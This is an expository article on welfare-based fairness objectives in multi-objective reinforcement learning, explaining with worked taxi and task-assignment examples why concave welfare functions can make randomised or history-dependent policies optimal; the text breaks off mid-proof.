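# Why welfare-based fairness objectives can require stochastic or history-dependent policies

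## Vector rewards, policies and welfare functions

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions. The software, or agent, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. A single number per step works well for an agent with one purpose, but less well for an agent that serves several people, because the total can be high even when some of them get nothing. Fair, or welfare-based, reinforcement learning therefore keeps a separate reward for each person and scores the agent with a function that favours balanced results. With this kind of score, the best decision rule may have to involve chance or depend on what each person has already received, neither of which is ever required in ordinary reinforcement learning.

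In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe a logistics company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. The total rises, but service to some locations gets worse because addresses close together are easier to serve. When the engineers raise the reward for the neglected locations, service to others gets worse. Fan and colleagues also built a small taxi environment with the same problem. A taxi drives around a grid with several pairs of origins and destinations. Passengers for every pair are always waiting, and the taxi carries only one at a time, so serving one pair leaves less time for the others.

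### The decision process

The usual model for such a problem is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a probability distribution over starting states, a discount factor, and a vector-valued reward function. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the taxi, the state is its position and its passenger, if any. With two neighbourhoods, North and South, dropping off a North passenger gives a reward of (1, 0), dropping off a South passenger gives (0, 1), and driving around gives (0, 0).

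Here each component of the reward vector belongs to a person or group, whereas in other applications the components stand for criteria such as cost and travel time. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose the same arrangement for pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. Each stakeholder has one reward component, and a welfare function aggregates across stakeholders.

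The return vector adds up the reward vectors of one episode, which for the taxi might be one shift:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9 and the taxi drops off a North, a South and another North passenger in three successive steps, the return is (1 + 0.81, 0.9) = (1.81, 0.9). Without discounting (γ = 1), it is (2, 1). Tasks that go on forever need γ below 1 to keep the sum finite, but short episodes don't need discounting.

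Returns vary from one episode to the next, so a decision rule also has a value vector, V = E[G], which is its expected return from the start. If half of all shifts end at (10, 0) and half at (2, 6), then V = (6, 3), although no shift ends there. The scalarized expected return (SER) is the score of this average, while the expected scalarized return (ESR) is the average of the scores of single episodes. These are different objectives when the scoring function is not a weighted sum.

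### Classes of policy

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a probability distribution. Policies also differ in the information they use. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, a time-dependent policy on the state and the step number, and a history-dependent policy also on what has happened so far. Deterministic and stochastic policies can each be any of these three types, as the taxi's choices at its depot show.

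| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Always drive north | Drive north with probability 1/2 |
| Time-dependent | Drive north at even steps, south at odd ones | Drive north with probability 0.9 early in the shift, 0.5 later |
| History-dependent | Drive to whichever neighbourhood has had fewer trips, north if they are level | The same, but flip a coin if they are level |

Each row contains the one above it as a special case, since a policy need not use all the information available to it. The top left cell is by far the smallest and the most convenient. With 3 states and 2 actions, there are only 2³ = 8 deterministic stationary policies, but a continuum of stochastic ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a history-dependent policy may, at worst, require a record of everything that has happened, and that practitioners in a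 field like healthcare may not accept a random number generator as part of the decision. These are practical reasons to use policies outside that cell only when the objective requires them.

Papers tend to call policies in both the middle and bottom rows "non-stationary". In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), the standard example of a non-stationary policy alternates between two actions according to the time step. Fan and colleagues use the word for a policy that depends on the rewards received so far, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses "non-stationary (adaptive)" for dependence on history in general. The difference matters because a time-dependent policy needs a clock, whereas a policy based on past rewards needs a running tally of what everyone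 has received.

### Why a single reward needs neither chance nor memory

Roijers and colleagues state the classical theorem that every infinite-horizon decision process with a single additive reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, which is the top left cell. "Additive" means that the return from now on equals this step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. The taxi's past earnings therefore add the same amount to the total whichever action it takes next, so they don't change which action is best.

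The full argument runs through the Bellman equation. Write V*(s) for the best expected return that any policy can achieve from state s, and s′ for the next state. Then

V*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV*(s′)].

Grand-Clément proves the theorem, for finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, roughly as follows. Putting any guess at V* into the right-hand side produces a new guess. If we do this to two different guesses, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size, so repeating the step drives all guesses to the same solution. If the agent takes an action that attains the maximum in each state, randomising cannot do better, because it earns a weighted average of the actions' values, which never exceeds the largest of them.

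A history-dependent policy cannot achieve an expected return above V*(s) either. If the agent follows any such policy for one step after a history ending in state s, and then receives the continuation value V*(s′), it expects at most V*(s), because V*(s) is already the maximum over actions. The same bound applies at each later step, so following the policy for H + 1 steps before receiving the continuation value also yields at most V*(s). The policy's actual expected return differs from this by a bounded quantity multiplied by γᴴ⁺¹, which vanishes as H grows.

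When there is a deadline, the best policy may depend on the step number. For example, a taxi driver with five minutes left on a shift should refuse a long ride that they would have accepted in the morning. The best policy can still be deterministic, and it becomes stationary if the state includes the time left.

The theorem survives the move to several people as long as the score is a fixed weighted sum. For a list of weights w, with w · V meaning "multiply each component by its weight and add",

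w · V = w · E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] = E[Σₜ γᵗ(w · rₜ)].

The right-hand side is the expected return of an ordinary problem whose single reward at each step is w · rₜ, so a deterministic stationary policy is optimal. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether the weights apply to each step, to whole episodes or to the average, as Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) note in *It's a matter of timescale*. Engineers use weights because these properties are convenient.

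Weights are a poor way to achieve fairness, though. Fan and colleagues observe that equal weights rank a return of (10, 0) above one of (4, 4). Other weights may not help either. Suppose four policies have value vectors (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) and (6, 3), and let the first person have weight w and the second 1 − w. The better of the two lopsided policies always scores at least 5, while the policy worth (4, 4) always scores 4. The policy worth (6, 3) scores 3 + 3w, which is less than 10w when w is at least 1/2 and less than 10(1 − w) when w is smaller. So no weights make either of the more balanced policies optimal. As w passes 1/2, the optimum jumps from serving only one person to serving only the other, much as happened with the delivery company. In their taxi world, Fan and colleagues found no weights that secured rewards for every pair of origin and destination.

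### Three welfare functions

A welfare function W turns a vector of individual returns v = (v₁, …, vₙ) into one score. Max-min welfare is the return of the worst-off person:

W(v) = min(v₁, …, vₙ).

Generalized Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest, v₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎, and then takes a weighted sum with positive, strictly decreasing weights that add up to 1:

W(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎.

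The largest weight thus goes to whoever happens to have least. For two people, 2/3 and 1/3 will do as weights. Nash welfare is the geometric mean:

W(v) = (v₁ × … × vₙ)^(1/n).

| Return vector | Plain average | Max-min | Gini (2/3, 1/3) | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (6, 3) | 4.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.24 |

All three welfare functions rank (10, 0) last, whereas the average ranks it first. Max-min ranks (4, 4) first because its lower return is higher, Nash welfare ranks (6, 3) first because its larger total outweighs its inequality, and the Gini function ties the two. The tie occurs only when the weight on the lower return is exactly 2/3. With slightly more weight (4, 4) wins, and with slightly less (6, 3) does. Below 4/7, (10, 0) ranks first. Choosing a welfare function and its weights therefore means choosing among different judgements of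 what is fair.

Three conditions on welfare functions are common in this literature. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, call them efficiency, impartiality and equity. Efficiency requires welfare to rise when one person gains and nobody loses. Impartiality requires welfare to stay the same when people's returns are swapped. Equity, the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, requires welfare to rise when a better-off person transfers to a worse-off one an amount smaller than the gap between them. For example, moving 1 unit turns (6, 3) into (5, 4). This raises max-min welfare from 3 to 4, Gini welfare from 4 to 4.33, and Nash welfare from 4.24 to 4.47, but leaves the plain average at 4.5. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a plain sum is efficient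 and impartial but not enough, because it does not respond to such transfers.

The Gini function meets all three conditions. Max-min meets the first and third only weakly, because it ignores everyone but the worst-off. It gives (4, 4) and (4, 9) the same score, and its score doesn't change when a transfer turns (9, 5, 1) into (8, 6, 1). Max-min and the plain average are the two extremes of the Gini family. The Gini function approaches max-min as all the weight moves to the lowest return, and it approaches the average as the weights become equal.

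Nash welfare meets the conditions as long as all returns are positive. If any return is zero, Nash welfare is zero whatever the others receive, and it has no sensible meaning when returns are negative. However, its ranking of policies does not depend on units, because multiplying one person's returns by ten multiplies every Nash score by the same factor. Fan and colleagues demonstrated this in a task where agents collected gold, gems and swords. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, an agent with fixed weights switched to swords and neglected gems, while the Nash agent kept roughly the same mix.

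All three functions are also concave, meaning that the score of an average of two vectors is at least the average of their scores. For example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have a Gini score of 3.33, while their average, (5, 5), has a score of 5. Concavity and impartiality together nearly imply the transfer principle. The vector (5, 4) is two thirds of (6, 3) plus one third of its mirror image, (3, 6). Impartiality gives the mirror images equal scores, so by concavity (5, 4) scores at least as high as they do. The transfer principle requires it to score strictly higher.

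For the Gini function, concavity follows from a second way of writing it, which Siddique and colleagues give alongside the sorted form. Assign the weights to the people in every possible order, compute the weighted sum each time, and take the smallest result:

W(v) = min over orderings σ of (w_σ(1)v₁ + … + w_σ(n)vₙ).

For (6, 3), weighting the first person's return by 2/3 and the second's by 1/3 gives 5, and swapping the weights gives 4, so the Gini score is 4. The smallest sum always comes from matching the largest weight with the smallest return, which is what sorting does. Two people have 2 orderings and five people have 120. Each ordering gives an ordinary weighted sum, for which the score of an average equals the average of the scores. Because the Gini score is the minimum of these sums, the score of an average is at least the average of the scores, so the function is concave.

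This form also shows where the single-reward theorem stops applying. The weights that count depend on who is behind in the end, which is unknown in advance. The agent also cannot score each step separately and add up the results. Under max-min, for example, rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are worth 0 each but 1 together. Vamplew and colleagues therefore stress that such a non-linear function applies to the accumulated return, not to the reward at each step. As Vamplew and Foale (2026) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, rewards already received can then change which action is best, so they are no longer a constant that can be ignored. Because the function is concave, a mixture of policies may also beat every fixed choice.

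## Deciding whether averages or single episodes must be fair

The taxi whose shifts end at (10, 0) or (2, 6) with equal chance has a max-min welfare of 3 if we score its average return, (6, 3). The single shifts score 0 and 2, which average to only 1. The designer therefore has to choose between the two criteria, which in symbols are:

SER = W(E[G])

ESR = E[W(G)]

Both expectations are over the episodes the policy produces. Economists make the same distinction under other names. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) calls SER the "ex-ante" objective and ESR the "ex-post" objective.

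When the welfare function is concave, ESR can never exceed SER, as Fan and colleagues point out. This is Jensen's inequality. For two possible returns a and b, with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is just the definition of concavity:

W(pa + (1 − p)b) ≥ pW(a) + (1 − p)W(b).

The left-hand side is SER and the right-hand side is ESR. With three possible returns, we can replace two of them by their average and apply the inequality, then split that average back into the two returns and apply the inequality again. The same argument works for any finite number of returns.

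SER and ESR are equal if every episode has the same outcome. For max-min, Gini and Nash welfare, they are also equal if everyone receives the same amount within each episode, even if that amount varies between episodes. This is because (x, x) has a welfare of x under all three functions, so both scores are the average of x. SER and ESR can therefore differ only if some episodes are unequal. SER is never lower than ESR, but a policy with a high SER can have an ESR of zero.

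### A shift with two trips

Vamplew and Foale use a very small environment to show why rewards already received can matter. In taxi terms, a shift has two trips, each worth 4 to either North or South. A dispatcher picks the first trip at random, so its reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance. The taxi then chooses whether the second trip serves North, for (4, 0), or South, for (0, 4). The state is the same after either first trip, so a policy that uses only the state cannot base the second trip on which side received the first.

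The table compares three policies for the second trip. Each cell in the last two columns lists max-min, Nash and Gini welfare, in that order.

| Second trip | Possible returns | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always South | (4, 4) or (0, 8), probability 1/2 each | (2, 6) | 2, 3.46, 3.33 | 2, 2, 3.33 |
| Fair coin | (4, 4) with probability 1/2, (8, 0) or (0, 8) with 1/4 each | (4, 4) | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 3.33 |
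| Whoever missed the first trip | Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

For the fixed policy, the Nash SER is the square root of 2 × 6, or 3.46. Its Nash ESR is 2, the average of the scores for (4, 4) and (0, 8), which are 4 and 0. The Gini score is 3.33 under both SER and ESR. North's return never exceeds South's under this policy, so it can always take the weight of 2/3, and the Gini function acts as an ordinary weighted sum.

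The coin makes the average perfectly fair but doesn't make single episodes any fairer. If the taxi serves South with probability p, the second trip evens out the first with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. So half of all shifts end at (4, 4), and in the other half one neighbourhood gets both trips, with North and South missing out equally often. The coin therefore doubles the max-min SER from 2 to 4 but leaves every ESR score unchanged.

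Remembering the first trip raises the ESR to 4 under all three functions. Memory helps with ESR because an action's effect on an episode's welfare depends on what each person already has. Randomizing between policies can help with SER because it produces a weighted average of their value vectors.

### Who receives the average

SER suits policies that run many times. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes many videos each day and cares about its average power consumption, throughput and latency. Their example for ESR is a patient who will be treated once and cares about the outcome of that treatment. A good average over many patients does not make up for a bad outcome for this patient.

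When the reward components belong to people, SER is justified only if the episode repeats and the same people are there each time. Suppose the coin-flipping taxi serves the same two customers for several shifts, and we apply max-min welfare to the average return over those shifts. The expected score is 2 for one shift, 2.75 for three, 3.30 for ten and 3.77 for a hundred. It approaches the SER of 4 as good and bad shifts cancel out for each customer. But if different passengers are waiting every day, each of them experiences only one shift, so the one-shift score of 2 applies.

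A fair average also has to be reached soon enough to meet people's needs. Dütting and colleagues mention disaster relief and critical public services, where governments must not let any population fall below a basic viability threshold. A region that receives no food this month may not be able to wait for a double share next month.

Fairness in every episode can be much harder to guarantee, though. Dütting and colleagues study an algorithm that divides one unit of a resource among n people. The values, which measure how much each person would benefit, are revealed one at a time, and the algorithm must fix each person's share before the next value is revealed. The benchmark is a "prophet" who sees all the values in advance. If the probability distributions are known, the algorithm can guarantee at least half of the prophet's SER for a family of welfare functions that runs from the plain average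 through Nash welfare to max-min. Under ESR, the best possible guarantee for functions more averse to inequality than Nash welfare is only 1/n of the prophet's score, which an equal split achieves even if the distributions are unknown. For Nash welfare itself, an equal split matches the prophet in every episode.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

In the two-trip shift, the designer didn't have to choose between the two criteria because one policy was best under both, but sometimes the criteria favour different policies. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance and a policy that always ends at (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε) for a small ε. Under Nash welfare with ε = 0.01, the first policy has an SER of 0.5, against 0.49 for the second, but its ESR is 0, against 0.49 for the second. Fan and colleagues maximise ESR because they do not want to treat a policy as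 fair if every episode is unfair and only the average across episodes is balanced.

The same conflict appears with other measures of fairness, such as envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) describes an allocation that is envy-free in expectation but has only a 0.0099 chance of being envy-free after the draw. Another allocation in the paper has a 0.99 chance of being envy-free after the draw, even though it is not envy-free in expectation.

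*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions. The objective is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which ranks return vectors in the same order as Nash welfare. The best policy for SER chooses between two of the actions with equal probability, and scores log 25 under SER but log 9 under ESR. The best policy for ESR always takes the third action and scores log 16 under both. Returns of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) would produce these scores. With those returns, every episode under the SER-optimal policy scores log 9, which is lower than the log 16 that the third action guarantees.

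The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects to criteria like SER for this reason. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), he imagines a climate change that will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse. Both results are much worse than no change. But because each region might gain or lose, expected well-being may not fall anywhere. A welfare function applied to expected well-being will then count the change as harmless, even though a bad result is certain.

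ESR has an awkward implication too, because it can favor an option that gives everyone less in expectation. In Fan and colleagues' example, the lottery has a Nash ESR of 0, so the sure return ranks higher even if it is only (0.01, 0.01), a fiftieth of what each person could expect from the lottery. The Gini function is less extreme. It scores (1, 0) at 1/3, so the lottery ranks higher once the sure return falls below 1/3 each. But a sure return of (0.4, 0.4) still ranks above the lottery, even though both people could expect more from the lottery.

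Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the principle that rules such choices out. They note that policy-makers do face them, and illustrate the problem with a 2009 US Preventive Services Task Force decision on mammograms. The advice in their title also applies to the lottery. If the planner knew how the draw would come out, the choice would be between (0.4, 0.4) and either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the planner would choose (0.4, 0.4) in both cases, not knowing which case holds seems a poor reason to choose differently. The argument is much weaker when the same people will face the same lottery many times, since the winners and losers of one draw are then not the winners and losers overall.

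Fleurbaey also shows which form of ESR to use. The result assumes that a policy is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible case. It also assumes that a gain for everyone is an improvement when there is no risk, and that a higher expected amount is better when people always receive equal amounts. Each outcome has an "equally distributed equivalent", the amount that would be just as good if everyone received it. By the first assumption, giving everyone this amount in place of the original outcome leaves the policy equally good. By the last, policies can then be ranked by the expected value of this amount. Max-min, Gini and Nash welfare are already equally distributed equivalents. For example, (6, 3) has a Nash welfare of 4.24, which makes it as good as (4.24, 4.24) by that measure.

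This matters because ESR, unlike SER, is sensitive to the scale of the welfare function. Suppose two people face a choice between a gamble, in which both receive 1 or both receive 9 with equal chance, and a sure return of 4 each. With the geometric mean as the welfare function, the gamble has an ESR of 5 and the sure return 4. With the sum of logarithms, the values are log 9 and log 16, so the ranking flips. Both people always receive the same amount, so the flip comes from the risk aversion added by the logarithm and has nothing to do with fairness.

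#### The dispute over lotteries

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a fair lottery makes an unequal outcome fair. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility theory, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, offered a counterexample in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen, producing utilities of (1, 0), or flip a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Harsanyi's axioms make the two policies equally good, but Diamond held that the coin flip is better because it gives both citizens a chance.

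Under SER, the coin has a max-min value of 0.5 and the direct gift has 0, which matches Diamond's ranking. Under ESR both have 0, because one citizen always ends up with nothing. Replacing max-min with another non-utilitarian welfare function would not make the timing irrelevant. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a social choice rule that wastes nothing and satisfies a certain linearity condition must be utilitarian, and interpreted the condition in terms of whether society judges welfare before or after uncertainty resolves.

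According to Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), Harsanyi replied in 1975 by asking why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer than the natural lottery that has already taken place through accidents of birth and life history. Epstein and Segal answer that a coin flip is called for only while the two options are equally good for society, and that the options may no longer be equally good after the natural lottery.

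They give a similar answer to another objection, that someone who values fair chances should ignore the result of the coin and keep flipping it forever. Once the first citizen has won a fair draw, the two no longer have equal claims. This means the planner must remember the draw, as their example with health and money shows. Two people flip a coin for one unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and there are two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. Welfare is the product of the two utilities. If each person gets one unit of money, the winner ends up with 12 and the loser with 2, so before the flip both expect 7 and the product of expectations is 49. If the loser gets all the money, the winner ends up with 10 and the loser with 3, so both expect 6.5 and the product is only 42.25. After the flip, however, giving the loser all the money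 looks better, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24.

A planner who maximises SER must therefore keep to the original plan and not reapply the same welfare function halfway through. Epstein and Segal keep the planner to the plan by updating the function after the flip. A planner who maximises ESR doesn't have this problem, because the original plan was already to compensate the loser.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, discuss a different reply, from the philosopher John Broome. If two patients have an equal claim to the only available kidney, losing a fair lottery for it is arguably a different outcome from never having had a chance. If the outcomes are described in a way that includes this difference, even a criterion based only on outcomes can favour the lottery. A learning agent's reward vector would then need a term for having had a fair chance.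 Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but warn that this does not settle how to describe them. Their own theory treats chances as goods that people can value for their own sake.

Societies accept some policies that are fair only before their outcomes are known. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) cites randomised experiments, which are informative because people with equal chances receive different treatments. Epstein and Segal add that drawing lots limits corruption and prejudice, a benefit that does not depend on any view about the fairness of chances.

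Diamond's example is weaker support for SER than it may seem, because it compares a lottery with naming a winner when every available outcome is unequal. Fan and colleagues compare a lottery with an almost equal division, so someone can agree with Diamond about the kidney and still prefer the almost equal division here. A designer who holds both views can maximise ESR and use SER to break ties. In the two-trip shift, this rule would choose the coin over always serving South if the taxi had no memory, and the history-dependent policy if it had memory. But if one patient would benefit slightly more from the kidney, there is no tie, and ESR with the Gini function gives it to that patient without a lottery.

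### Several timescales at once

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can require several criteria, because effects on people build up over different periods. A high dose of a toxic substance can cause harm within a day, which requires a utility function applied to each step's reward. A moderate dose can cause harm over a month, which requires ESR with month-long episodes. A low dose can cause harm over many months, which requires SER.

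In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise. Without the noise, the doses are as follows.

| Worker | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
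| 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The dose thresholds are 25 a day and 400 a month, and they conflict. Only worker 1 can do task 1 without exceeding the daily threshold, but doing it every day adds up to 525 a month. Sharing the task with worker 2 lowers worker 1's monthly total but puts worker 2 over the daily threshold. The group can't meet the monthly threshold even if the daily one is ignored, since the most even rotation gives everyone about 406 a month.

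Mertens and colleagues trained a separate algorithm for each criterion, with three random seeds, and compared the results over 50 runs of the learned policies. The algorithm for the single-day criterion mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills. The ESR algorithm rotated them and kept everyone near 400 a month, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER algorithm protected workers 1 and 2 but often put worker 3, the least skilled, on the most toxic task. A fourth algorithm, which maximised the product of the daily, monthly and long-run utilities, did so even more often. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more workers or better protection, which it might not notice if it looked at only one timescale.

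The experiment is less informative about the difference between SER and ESR. Its utility function adds up an S-shaped score for each worker, which is close to 1 well below the threshold, 1/2 at the threshold and close to 0 well above it. Because this function is not concave, the total can be higher when one worker is sacrificed. Without noise, always giving task 1 to worker 3, task 2 to worker 1 and task 3 to worker 2 scores about 1.98 out of 3, whereas the even rotation scores about 1.40. The noise over a month is too small to reverse this, so the fixed assignment should also score higher under ESR. The ESR algorithm's balanced schedule was therefore probably not optimal for its own objective, and some of the contrast comes from the algorithms. Using the worst-off worker's score instead of the sum would have favoured the rotation under both criteria.

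Kim and colleagues propose an objective that can combine two of the timescales. It has the form W(E[F(G)]), where F converts an episode's return vector G into one or more scores and W combines the averages of these scores. The objective is SER if F leaves the returns unchanged, and ESR if F is a welfare function and W leaves the average score unchanged. For the toxic tasks, F could turn each worker's monthly dose into a health score, and W could then take the lowest average score. Daily harm could be included as additional reward components.

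A weighted average of SER and ESR is a more doubtful compromise. Fleurbaey objects that such combinations have the drawbacks of both criteria, since they can still select a policy whose every outcome is worse than the alternative, or one that leaves everyone with less in expectation.

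## Fair averages: when a randomised policy beats every fixed one

Suppose the designer uses SER, so that only the value vector counts. A problem with one state and three actions, which Roijers and colleagues adapted from D. J. White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), shows that a fixed choice can be suboptimal. The actions give two people rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the agent chooses again at every step, forever. Always taking the first action gives a discounted return of (3/(1 − γ), 0). Multiplying by 1 − γ converts this to a per-step average of (3, 0). This doesn't change the ranking of policies, because max-min, Gini and Nash welfare all scale in proportion to the returns.

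| Policy | Average per step | Max-min | Gini (2/3, 1/3) | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | (3, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the second | (0, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the third | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First or second, probability 1/2 each | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best fixed action scores 1 under all three functions, and the even mix scores 1.5. No policy can score higher, because none of the three functions exceeds the plain average of the two returns, and no action has an average above 1.5.

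If the third action gives rewards of (2, 2) instead, randomising doesn't help. Always taking that action scores 2, and no policy can score higher because no action has a plain average above 2. If the third action gives (c, c), the coin flip is better when c is below 1.5, and always taking the third action is optimal when c is 1.5 or more.

In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) use the same example in smaller units, with actions that give rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and a compromise of (2/3, 2/3). They point out that neither person would choose the compromise for themselves. An agent that explores by letting each person's learning algorithm take control would therefore probably try the compromise too rarely to discover that it is the fair optimum.

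### The set of achievable averages

If a policy with value vector u runs with probability p and one with value vector v runs otherwise, the mixture has value vector pu + (1 − p)v. Every point on the line segment between two achievable vectors is therefore achievable, so the achievable vectors form a convex set. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that, for discounted returns, this set is a closed polytope (a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners) and that deterministic stationary policies attain its corners.

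This follows from the single-reward theorem. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies. If some other policy's value vector were not a weighted average of theirs, a flat surface would separate it from the set of all such averages. Some list of weights, perhaps including negative ones, would then give that policy a higher weighted sum than every deterministic stationary policy. But maximising a weighted sum is an ordinary single-reward problem, for which some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, so no such policy exists. Roijers and colleagues use this argument for the Pareto front, the part of the boundary where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

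In White's problem the set is a triangle with corners at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the fair optimum is the midpoint of the longest side, (1.5, 1.5). A concave welfare function can peak between corners like this, whereas a weighted sum always has a maximum at a corner.

Of the four policies in the earlier discussion of weights, worth (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) and (6, 3), the last two can each be improved on by mixing the first two. An even mix is worth (5, 5), which is better for both people than (4, 4). Running the first with probability 0.65 and the second otherwise is worth (6.5, 3.5), which is better for both than (6, 3). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when stochastic policies are allowed, every policy on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum. Weights are still a poor way to find the fair policy. With equal weights, (5, 5) and (10, 0) both score 5, as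 does every point between them, so a standard solver may well return (10, 0).

A deterministic stationary policy is enough for SER exactly when the value vector of some such policy maximises welfare over the convex set. This depends on the welfare function as well as the environment. Suppose a one-state problem has two actions, with reward vectors (6, 2) and (2, 3). Each action has a max-min score of 2, but taking the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 yields (2.8, 2.8), so max-min welfare requires randomising. The Gini and Nash scores are highest at (6, 2), at 3.33 and 3.46, and any randomising lowers them.

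A designer can test whether a fixed policy is optimal by solving one ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which maximises a weighted sum of people's values. Each person's weight is the rate at which welfare rises when that person gains a little, starting from the policy's value vector. Because welfare is concave, the policy is optimal if it maximises this weighted sum. At (6, 2) the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 for the Gini function, 0 and 1 for max-min, and proportional to 1/6 and 1/2 for Nash. The test compares (6, 2) with (2, 3), and (6, 2) passes under the Gini weights, by 3.33 to 2.67, and under the Nash weights, by 2 to 1.83. It fails under the max-min weights, where it scores 2 and (2, 3) scores 3.

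The Gini and max-min functions have a kink where two people are equally well off, so several lists of weights are valid there, and the policy only has to pass with one of them. In White's original problem, (1, 1) fails with all of them, because it scores 1 under any weights that add up to 1, while one of the lopsided actions always scores at least 1.5.

### Why memory is unnecessary for SER

A policy could also remember what each person has received and compensate whoever is behind. Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove that this can't improve the SER of discounted returns if the agent may randomise, because some stationary stochastic policy is always optimal. Wakuta's *A note on the structure of value spaces* (1999) had already shown that if deterministic stationary policies generate a face of the achievable set, any point on that face is the value of a randomisation. Weng's *Fairness in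 Reinforcement Learning* (2019) posed the general problem of maximising a fair welfare function of the value vector.

The proof relies on the occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Suppose a taxi starts in the north of a city. At each step it can stay, which gives North a reward of 1, or cross a one-way bridge to the south, which gives South a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. With γ = 0.9, staying forever gives North and South discounted returns of (10, 0), and crossing immediately gives (0, 10). A policy that flips a fair coin at the start and sticks to the result gives (5, 5) in expectation, but it has to store the result. Its occupancy measure is 5 for staying, 0.5 for crossing and 4.5 for driving in the south.

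The occupancy measure determines everyone's expected return. If Rᵢ(s, a) is person i's expected reward for taking action a in state s, then

Vᵢ = Σₛ,ₐ Rᵢ(s, a)x(s, a).

For the taxi, this gives 5 for North and 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 for South. Any two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same SER, whatever the welfare function.

Every policy's occupancy measure also satisfies a balance equation for each state:

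Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′)x(s′, a′).

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. For the north, this gives 5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0.9 × 5. The equation holds even for policies with memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

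Now define a stationary policy that takes each action in proportion to how often the original policy took it in that state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σᵦ x(s, b).

The new taxi crosses the bridge with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 at every step it spends in the north, and has nothing to remember.

It remains to check that the new policy has the same occupancy measure. Write d(s) for the discounted visits to s. Since x(s, a) = d(s)π(a | s) for the original policy, its visits satisfy

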